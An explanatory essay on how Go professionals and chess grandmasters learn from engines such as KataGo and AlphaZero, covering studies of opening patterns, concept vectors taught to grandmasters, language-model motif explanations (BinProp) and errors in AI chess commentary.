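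These gains are calculated as if an engine would play the rest of the game. The KataGo developer warns that a small advantage in the opening matters much less to people, because they will make larger mistakes later. Some evidence suggests that better moves still won games. Players under 28 improved more than older players, by 0.21 to 0.27 points per move, and their chance of winning rose by about three percentage points relative to the older group. Young players may also have been improving for other reasons.

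### Better moves that the engine would not have played

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players could have produced all of these changes by memorising the engine's top moves. In one test, they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining 60% also rose after 2016, by a similar amount.

This is the most useful result for anyone looking for simpler moves, because the professionals were choosing moves that KataGo would not have chosen and losing fewer points with them than before. Very roughly, if 40% of moves before 2017 lost nothing and the average loss was 2.47 points, the other moves lost about four points each. Players could therefore improve a lot on those moves without choosing the engine's move. But the study does not show whether players picked these moves because they found them easier to handle.

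The test is also less strict than it looks, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still come from an engine. A player could have memorised it from Leela Zero, from an older version of KataGo, or from the second line of KataGo's list. Memory could have played some part in the other results as well:

| What Shin and colleagues examined | Result after 2016 | How memory could still contribute |
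|---|---|---|
| Moves 21 to 50, when 99% of games have already left all earlier games | Quality rose | A familiar corner pattern can appear on a new board |
| Replies to an opponent who had just left the engine's preferred line | Quality rose | Players also memorise the replies to common deviations |
| Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice | They came earlier | Another engine may have suggested them |
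| Novelty after adding 600,000 engine moves to the collection before 2016 | The trend hardly changed | Those moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves |

Together, the tests make it very unlikely that players only repeated memorised sequences. But they cannot distinguish a player who has grasped a general idea from one who has memorised many local patterns and combines them well. Knowing and combining patterns still helps in new positions, so it may be as useful as being able to explain a move in words.

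The improvement fades quickly as a game goes on. Choi and colleagues found that young players' extra gain was 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.053 over the first 180. If these are simple averages, the gain after move 30 was about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the gain in the opening. This suggests that repetition matters, because someone who plays a hundred practice games against an engine sees similar openings many times but rarely sees the same middle-game position twice.

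### Four corner patterns take over

Openings in Go consist largely of joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both players with a fair result. Professionals had refined them over centuries. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned without human games and rediscovered the standard joseki within 40 days of training, according to Silver. It then dropped some of them for previously unknown patterns, which professionals began to study.

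In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and counted only the first corner in which the players fought. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13% of the total. Their share rose to 37% after the first strong public engine appeared. The most popular new pattern, previously almost unknown, soon accounted for 18.7% by itself.

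Their second measure is the chance that two corners picked at random show the same pattern, calculated by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to 0.05, the value for 20.

Move-by-move engine scores showed that the new patterns were more balanced than the old ones, so professionals had good reason to change. Professionals also played the new patterns faster and spent the saved time on later stages, where preparation helps less. A thoroughly studied pattern is easier to handle than an unfamiliar one, even if an engine had to find it first. Shin Jinseo's corner sequence against KataGo is an extreme case, since without years of study it would have been one of the hardest things he could have chosen.

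### Do the strongest players understand more?

Top players changed the most. Choi and colleagues compared the highest-ranked tenth of professionals with the lowest-ranked tenth. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns the top group started and 52.6% of those the bottom group started. In 2003, the same ten patterns had made up less than 5% in either group.

The study attributes the difference to understanding. Engines show which pattern is better but not why, and the strongest professionals are best able to work out the reason and find the right moves afterwards. This is plausible, and it would mean that the same pattern is simpler for a strong player than for a weak one. But the data show only which patterns people played, so they can't distinguish a professional who copies eight moves without understanding them from one who could explain them.

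Several other explanations fit just as well. The top players may study more, or have better computers and coaches. They also have more to gain from a small opening advantage, because they make fewer mistakes that would cancel it. Age and nationality probably matter too, since the earlier study by Choi and colleagues found the largest gains among young players and among the Chinese and South Koreans, who are likely to be common in the top group. Even among the weakest professionals, more than half of corner patterns in 2021 came from the same short list, so a player evidently doesn't need exceptional skill to adopt these patterns.

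A better test would be to measure how well players reply when an opponent leaves the pattern. If understanding explains the difference, the top group's replies to unexpected moves should have improved more than the bottom group's. Shin and colleagues found that such replies improved after 2016, but they reported one trend for all professionals together. The idea that top players changed more because they understood more remains a reasonable guess until someone splits those replies by player strength.

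### Learning from a number

Shin Jinseo has described how he learns from an engine's winning chances alone. A move that lowers his winning chance from 60% to 40% is an error, and one that lowers it from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. Before strong engines, he and his colleagues would replay a game and argue about where it had gone wrong. He said the engines had made those discussions almost meaningless.

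Morse uses the numbers more like an experimenter. He forms a theory, for instance that a certain exchange should gain half a point, and tests it on KataGo. If KataGo estimates a three-point loss instead, he thinks about why and revises the theory. He has to come up with every idea himself and uses the engine only to check whether it is wrong. He warns against looking at the engine's answers first, because a player who has seen them no longer has a question to ask. In his experience, weak players have become far too sure that a move is right because KataGo recommends it.

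John Roycroft had this kind of feedback from Thompson's database, yet he only partly mastered the ending of two bishops against a knight. The Go players had two advantages over him. Go openings repeat the same local shapes, so a lesson from one game applies in the next. Also, one wrong move in Roycroft's ending could throw away the win, whereas a slightly worse move in a Go opening lowers a player's chance of winning by a few percentage points. The game is still playable, so the player can learn from near-misses.

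### More new moves and fewer patterns

The two large studies measured variety differently, so their seemingly opposite findings can both be right. Shin and colleagues followed the sequence of moves on the whole board and found that players left known paths earlier, while Choi and colleagues looked at a single corner and found that players settled on a few patterns. Two games can begin with the same popular corner pattern and differ by move ten because the players have moved differently elsewhere.

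Choi's method may also exaggerate the narrowing. It leaves out corners where the players did not strictly alternate, which happens when one plays elsewhere and the other adds a second move in the corner. Morse says the main thing players learned about openings from the engines was that they can break off a pattern at any moment. In his view, top players now rely less on long memorised sequences and more on general principles, and in games against each other they no longer use most of what they learn from engines. The data end in 2021, so we cannot tell from them whether variety has since recovered.

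Whether the loss matters depends on how much worse the abandoned patterns were. For a professional whose opponents have all studied the same engines, a disadvantage of one or two percentage points may be worth avoiding. An amateur seems to have little reason to care, since almost any later mistake will do more damage. Yet amateurs followed the professionals. One average player in the LessWrong discussion describes a corner sequence that is common at his level, and says its older variations have disappeared completely. He writes that those variations did not lose games. He and his opponents stopped playing them because they had heard that the moves were now bad, and they lack the skill to understand the difference.

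## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters

Go professionals learned from engines by studying their moves, so it is hard to say which ideas any one player took from the engines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford (2025) tried a more direct approach in chess. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. Schut and colleagues take this as early evidence that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people and that people can learn it.

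### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero never saw a human game in training, yet its network contains a good deal of ordinary chess knowledge, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed. A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with facts that matter to players, such as whether a side still has both its bishops or could be mated on the next move. They looked for a weighted sum of the activations that predicted each label. If such a sum also works on new positions, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to extract.

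After about 32,000 of the million training steps, researchers could read many concepts from the network, usually from the first half of its layers. The network's evaluations also came to roughly match the piece values that beginners learn. But this method finds only concepts that somebody has thought to label, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could learn something new from the network, beyond finding human knowledge in it.

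### How two lines of play define a concept

To find concepts without labels, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. From one position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and many that it rates lower. They reasoned that a deliberate plan should have more of something along the preferred line than along an inferior one, even if nobody has a word for it. They represent that something as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Such a list is a vector, and it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. To find it, they solve this problem:

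minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) the activations after t half-moves of the chosen line, z⁻(t) the activations at the same point in the inferior line, and T the length of the lines. The product v · z scores a position by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The task is to find the weights that make this sum as small as possible while scoring the chosen line at least as high as the inferior line at every step. Keeping the sum small pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the vector is sparse, meaning it uses few activations. The problem is also convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

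An invented layer with three activations shows how this works. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher at each step:

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score with v = (0, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, step 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inferior line, step 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen line, step 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
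| Inferior line, step 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Activation 1 is higher in the chosen line at the first step but lower at the second, and activation 2 is the same in both lines at the first step. Only activation 3 differs between the lines in the same direction at both steps, so it gets all the weight.

Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several inferior ones that branch off at different points. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. They also discarded pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary. The method therefore cannot explain why an engine prefers one of two nearly equal moves.

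One of the concepts seems to involve moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the opposite wing, a slow plan but the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues warn that any such label oversimplifies the concept.

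### Two filters

The optimisation alone is weak evidence that a concept exists. If the lines are ten half-moves long and the inferior ones branch off at five points, there are at most 50 inequalities, while the layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will almost always satisfy the inequalities, even if it represents nothing that applies outside that one position.

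Schut and colleagues therefore started with positions likely to contain advanced ideas, choosing positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, which gives an expected score of about 61% against the other. They then applied two filters to the vectors they found.

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions in which it also separates the chosen line from an inferior one. They picked a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, students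 learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, the students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

The second filter tests whether a concept is new. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from either set:

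novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this figure was positive for every number of directions they used. The first filter removed 97.6% of the vectors and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 out of every 1,000.

The novelty filter measures human knowledge indirectly. It uses AlphaZero's activations, and a network trained on AlphaZero's games may simply make finer distinctions in positions like those in the games. Grandmasters' games also record only the moves they played, so an idea that grandmasters know but usually reject, or that their opponents prevent, could look new.

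### Before and after the lesson

The four players rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all have held a world championship title of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. At least one of them, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play well, because he had co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues and analysed games between different versions of AlphaZero for it.

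Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some relevant variations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the tests before and after the lesson. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together, and they never described the concepts in words.

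| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25% to 47%. Nearly half the gain came from the first player. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

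Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average would still be significant at 0.32, but not if the gains varied somewhat more. A simpler test counts only rises and falls. If the two were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

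The players got credit only for finding AlphaZero's solution, so a near-best move that a player could handle well would count as a failure. McGrath and colleagues had already found that AlphaZero's preferences can be partly accidental. They compared four separately trained copies of the network in a famous opening position where experts consider two replies equally good. Two copies gave one reply a probability of at least 85% and the other less than 8%, and the remaining two did the reverse. This is less of a problem for the puzzles, because they rely on search as well as the network, and Schut and colleagues had excluded lines with similar evaluations. Still, the scores don't show how much worse the grandmasters' own moves were than AlphaZero's.

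### The same square, one move later

In one puzzle from the first round, a grandmaster chose the right square for a bishop but missed AlphaZero's way of getting there. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

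The pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen from the bishop behind it. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven. White has no quick checkmate and continues bringing out pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

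Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but say the novelty is combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice. The Lichess blogger is less sure that the players lacked a concept. In his view, people often recognise an idea but reject the move because they miss something in the variations, and comparing several ideas can be harder than finding them. The grandmasters may have failed because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. He also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop's detour, which a player could understand without seeing the queen sacrifice. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights and get a good position by advancing the f-pawn, and this plan is less effective when Black has a pawn on h6.

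The same grandmaster missed another puzzle on this concept, where AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. After seeing the solution, the player easily explained that the move keeps a black knight out of e4 and protects the pawn on f4. But five moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the pawn in front of White's king to open lines, which the player called "not natural". Explaining the queen move was therefore much easier than finding the plan behind it, and the study did not test whether the player could have continued the plan after that move.

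The players described other solutions as "something new" and "very complicated". On the concept behind these two puzzles, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four, but Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. Their analysis of related concepts links this one to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is far from an explanation a player could use.

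### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The players may have improved without learning any particular concept, just by learning that AlphaZero's answer is usually not the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. In a rough calculation, a player who picks at random from four plausible moves, one of them correct, will be right 25% of the time. If the lesson teaches them only to rule out the two most natural moves, and the answer is never one of those two, they will be right 50% of the time. The players' actual scores rose from 25% to 47%.

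Schut and colleagues reply that top players are harder to prime than weaker ones because they always look for unusual moves. This is reasonable, but the players missed three-quarters of the puzzles in the first round, so a general hint could still have improved their scores a lot.

A control group would have helped settle the matter. Schut and colleagues compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random AlphaZero positions when they taught the student networks, but not when they taught the grandmasters. Even with four players, they could have added puzzles on concepts that a player had not studied and checked whether those scores rose too. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with stricter comparisons. All learners received recommended moves, but some got a useful explanation, some an empty one and some none. The lessons covered basic tactics,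 and participants for such a study are much easier to find than world champions.

The players also studied different concepts, so each concept was tested on one person with only a few puzzles. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference between the two sets, but four puzzles can easily be harder than another four by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say firm conclusions need a larger study. They also suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This could help separate gaps in knowledge from gaps in calculation, because a player with the right idea would soon see where they had miscalculated.

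### How much of AlphaZero's knowledge is within reach?

Even if the grandmasters did learn all the concepts, the study would provide little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. The experiment was designed to find teachable ideas, so the players saw only concepts that the student networks could learn. It would have missed any that were too complex to teach through a small set of examples.

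The first filter removed 97.6% of the vectors, but this is not an estimate of how many ideas humans can't learn. Many of those vectors probably fit only a single position by chance. Schut and colleagues also attribute the figure to their rule for choosing a student, which required a version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the finished network. The filter may therefore have removed some vectors because the available students already played the right moves.

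An early version of AlphaZero is also an odd substitute for a grandmaster. Schut and colleagues show learning curves for a student with 16,000 training iterations. When McGrath and colleagues asked Kramnik to assess AlphaZero at 16,000 steps in their own training run, he found it had only a crude understanding of piece values. That version lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000 steps. If the two 16,000-step networks were similar, the filter mainly shows that a weak network can learn from the examples. A grandmaster might learn things that this student could not, or fail to learn something that it picked up easily.

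### Later work on concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero is not public, so later researchers have mostly worked with other networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of chosen and inferior lines to Leela Chess Zero. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that express activations as combinations of a few features, to try to catalogue strategic ideas.

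Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. In the early layers, they could detect human concepts such as a well-placed knight with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. They conclude that stronger play comes from increasingly alien representations. A less dramatic explanation, which McGrath and colleagues had suggested for AlphaZero, is that later layers may be selecting a move and no longer have to keep the concept in a readable form.

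Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts carried over to Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. With one method, accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 84% to 72%. A network's seemingly general concept may therefore depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. The same could be true of Schut and colleagues' vectors, which they tested only on ordinary chess.

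A network can also represent a concept without showing it in its moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines a chess network that imitates players of different strengths. Simple probes detected 172 chess concepts in the network with an average accuracy of about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed when the network imitated weaker players, so its weaker play did not come from losing those concepts. This fits the Lichess blogger's view that the grandmasters may have known the relevant ideas and still chosen other moves.

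None of the grandmasters received a verbal explanation they could apply elsewhere. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) later tried to get such explanations from language models.

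## Explaining engine moves in words: the 2026 motif study

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, will explain any chess move in fluent sentences. In October 2026, Press and Golubev published a test of whether such explanations also hold for positions outside the model's examples. Eight models did badly when simply asked for an explanation. They did better after building up a stock of chess ideas and trying each one on 200,000 positions.

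### Comparing two moves

Press and Golubev want an explanation of an engine's move to name a feature that becomes true after the best move and stays false after a weaker alternative. They call such a feature a motif. For example, "White's king is safe" may be true, but it does not explain the engine's choice if the king is just as safe after the second-best move.

The difference may not matter until several moves later. In the AlphaZero puzzle with the bishop's detour, for example, the pawn on h6 did not matter until White gave up the queen. Press and Golubev therefore compare boards that arise 8 to 26 half-moves after the starting position.

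Their test uses 100 positions from different master games. In each, Stockfish's best move gives the player to move an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, and every other move loses that advantage. Each position comes with three sets of boards:

| Set | How the boards arise | Boards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | The best move, then good play by both sides | 12 | Kept |
| Negatives | The weaker alternative, then good play by both sides | 12 | Missing from the start |
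| Nearby negatives | The best move, then a later slip by the player who is ahead | 8 | Lost on the way |

Stockfish supplies all the lines, so the language model doesn't have to calculate them. The model gets four positives and four negatives, and writes each motif as a short computer function that returns true or false for any board. A good motif returns true for the positives and false for the rest. Press and Golubev test each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight new nearby negatives. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds. A motif that is right on seven positives, all eight negatives and two nearby negatives is 71% accurate overall, but scores 25%.

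This strict rule catches motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6". In one position, the best move was a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative was a queen capture on b5. Black had a pawn on d6 in the positives but not in the negatives, so the motif separated the two sets perfectly. But the pawn only showed which line the board came from, since in a nearby negative it was still on d6 and the advantage had gone. A coach could still make the motif sound convincing, because a pawn on d6 may support the centre or be a target.

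Most explanations from direct prompting failed in this way. One motif from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5. Another, from Anthropic's Opus 5, required only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both were true on every nearby negative and scored zero. Some were good, such as a GPT-5.5 motif about an advanced white bishop attacking a square next to Black's king, which scored 87.5%.

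### The BinProp loop

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (for "binary properties"), looks for general ideas before it explains any particular move. It uses 100,000 positions in which the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and 100,000 in which that player is behind by as much. The following loop runs 100 times:

1. The language model proposes a motif, with a name, a one-sentence description and a function.
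2. BinProp runs the function on both sets. The motif's separation is the percentage of winning positions where it is true minus the percentage of losing ones. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its separation is 56 points.
3. BinProp rejects the motif if its separation is one point or less.
4. BinProp then checks for overlap. It takes the winning positions where the new motif is true and counts how many also satisfy each motif already in the stock. If the share is above 70% for any of them, the new motif gets in only if it has a larger separation than the motifs it overlaps, which it then replaces.
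5. The model gets the result, with some example positions if the motif failed, and proposes another.

One rejected motif covered favourable trades, such as an extra knight for one or two pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was ahead in material in every one, so it overlapped 100% with the old motif for being ahead in material. The new motif's separation was only 9.7 points, against 56 for the old one.

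To explain a move, BinProp tests each motif in its stock on the example boards. A motif's fit is the lower of two figures, the share of positive examples where it is true and the share of negative examples where it is false. BinProp multiplies each motif's fit by its separation and picks the three motifs with the highest products.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |
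| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |

Every model improved, although DeepSeek's gain could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.8 points. All eight also improved in Go. Seven improved in draughts, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

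The feedback in the loop may matter less than it seems. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all did better when they proposed each motif independently, with no feedback. The ranking formula made little difference either, since picking at random among the motifs that fitted the example boards worked about as well. But the check against those boards was essential. When Press and Golubev ranked Qwen's motifs by separation alone, removing the check cut its score from 17.8% to 1.6%.

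### What a score of 30% means

A function that tossed a coin for each board would average about 35%, because the lowest of three counts, each out of eight fair tosses, averages 2.8. This 35% is higher than BinProp's best result. Real motifs can do worse than a coin because boards from the same line look alike. An irrelevant motif tends to return the same result for the positives and the nearby negatives, so it gets one of the two sets completely wrong. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but a score of 29.6% does not mean that three in ten explanations are right.

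The coin also raises a doubt about the comparison. The value of a motif with many conditions changes from board to board more often than the value of "White's queen is on d1", and the motif might score higher for that reason alone. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas. But Press and Golubev have evidence that higher scores also reflect better chess knowledge. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and used each one to pick the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66), which random changes in value would not produce.

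A player would still have trouble using many of the motifs. Fable 5's "calm parity squeeze against a structurally burdened opponent" applies if the enemy has a knight stranded at the edge, a bishop buried behind blocked pawns, or shut-in rooks, among other things. Opus 5 scored only half a point less, and 20 of its 30 motifs each contain a single idea, such as an enemy knight or bishop with almost no safe squares. Its list is better for someone who wants to remember the ideas at the board.

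### Fifteen titled players choose

Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, mostly FIDE Masters, a title two levels below grandmaster. The same language model wrote both explanations in a pair, one through direct prompting and one through BinProp. The players did not know which was which. They chose the explanation that better explained why one position was better than another.

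The titled players chose BinProp's explanation in 139 of 232 cases, or 59.9%. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the study does not establish that titled players prefer BinProp. Even if the true figure is 60%, they would choose the direct explanation 40% of the time, although BinProp's average score was about three times as high.

On questions where everyone agreed, BinProp's share rose to 74.6%, but most of this rise could come from counting only unanimous answers. If each player independently chose BinProp 60% of the time, it would be the choice in 69% of agreements between two players and 77% of agreements among three. The interval for these questions, 48.4% to 94.7%, also includes 50%.

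The players said which explanation they liked, but nobody tested whether it helped them choose better moves. The wording may also have influenced them. BinProp's scores apply to the functions, which a language model then turns into prose. A script checks facts such as where the pieces are, but the prose itself isn't scored.

### Using a motif to check a move

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, has said that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Motifs only partly restore that ability. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp does not use Stockfish's internal workings, whereas the concept vectors in the grandmaster study came from AlphaZero's network. Stockfish may choose a move because of one long line, while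 the motif describes what many good positions after that move have in common.

A motif can show a player what to aim for, but it can't confirm that the move is sound. Stockfish chose the lines and decided which boards were good. If it misjudged the position, BinProp would look for a motif that fit the misjudgement and might well find one. To check a move, a player also has to work out how to answer the opponent's replies, which a motif doesn't show. It is more useful for comparing moves. If the explanation is that Black's king comes under pressure, the player can try their own preferred move and see whether the same pressure appears. If it does, the explanation doesn't distinguish the two moves.

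The test also leaves out near-best moves, because the alternative is always at least 75 centipawns worse. Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37, comparing it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. They found three properties that held eight half-moves after move 37 but not after the alternatives. KataGo's developer considers other moves about equally good, so these properties may describe how the games would differ, but they are not reasons to prefer move 37.

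In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, the source of Anand's remark, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested how explanations affected people's play. Thirty university students solved puzzles from a children's tactics book with no help, with the book's own explanation, or with a plan that a language model had written from Stockfish's lines. The results are average winning chances at the end of the puzzle, calculated with the Lichess curve. Perfect play would reach 72.2%.

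| Opponent's replies | No text | Book's text | Language model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best reply | 45.2% | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| Of three strong replies, the one the student handled worst | 43.7% | 53.1% | 51.3% |

Both texts helped. The language model's text helped more along the principal variation and the book's helped more off it, which is plausible, but the differences are small for a study of 30 people. In a separate test with language models as the players, naming the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", made no difference to the stronger model. A motif may therefore be too general to help a player continue after the move.

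When Press and Golubev adapted this method to their own test, it scored less than 3%. An explanation can evidently help people continue a game even if it contains no idea that distinguishes good boards from bad ones.

### When the words are wrong

A computer evaluates all these motifs, so they are at least true of the boards they describe. Ordinary commentary has no such safeguard. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, broke commentary on 325 moves into small claims and checked them with chess software. In one example, according to the commentary, a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen is in the centre, but it does not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. A player who trusted the commentary might plan the next move around winning the bishop.

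GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, got 22.0% of its claims wrong. It was also poor at detecting when a move it had to explain was a mistake, scoring 12.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. These errors are hard to notice from the writing alone. A language model used as a judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were wrong.

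A strong player can write poor explanations too. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a small language model to a network from Leela to make QUEEN. It plays at about 2697 on the Lichess blitz scale, near the median grandmaster's 2730. Its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess ideas, while GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 600 points weaker as a player, scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so the comparison may be biased, but Bhaskar and colleagues concede the weakness in QUEEN's explanations. QUEEN learned from its own combined explanations, and they think false descriptions of motifs may have survived from one round of training to the next.

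Using the right chess terms is not a reliable sign of a good move either. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) expressed seven tactics, such as forks and pins, as readable rules that suggest moves. Compared with Stockfish's choices, every rule did worse than random legal moves, although the measure adds up errors over as many as three suggestions and may be unfair to the rules. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) found that in rook endings, an older language model chose the correct move 9% of the time when its explanation mentioned a typical motif and 14% of the time when the explanation did not.

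Parfenova also gave a language model short explanations written for other puzzles. Given only the position, the model had the correct move among its three most probable moves in 42% of 50 puzzles. Adding an irrelevant explanation lowered this to 26%. Nobody has run this experiment on people, but a player who is unsure of a position could be misled in the same way.

Commentary can also emphasise the wrong moments. One system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) focused on evaluation changes of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and skipped sacrifices and quiet winning moves because they hardly changed the evaluation.

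Access to an engine reduces some of these problems. In the tests by Hebbar and colleagues, GPT-5.4's false claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2% when it could use Stockfish and look up facts about the board, and its score for recognising bad moves rose to 97.6. But its commentary covered only 44% of the points that expert annotators had made, about the same as before.

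## Chess programs that play without search: how much the deep lines add

The usual explanation for engine moves that people can't follow is that they depend on lines too long for a person to calculate. Researchers can test this by having a network choose its move from the current position alone, without search. Such networks play fast chess about as well as grandmasters, and adding search raises their rating by several hundred points.

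### DeepMind's network of 2024

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluated moves and would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years.

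The network takes a position and a move, and estimates the probability that the winning chance falls in each of 128 equal bands. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected winning chance, without examining the opponent's replies. It can't rely on memorized answers alone, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

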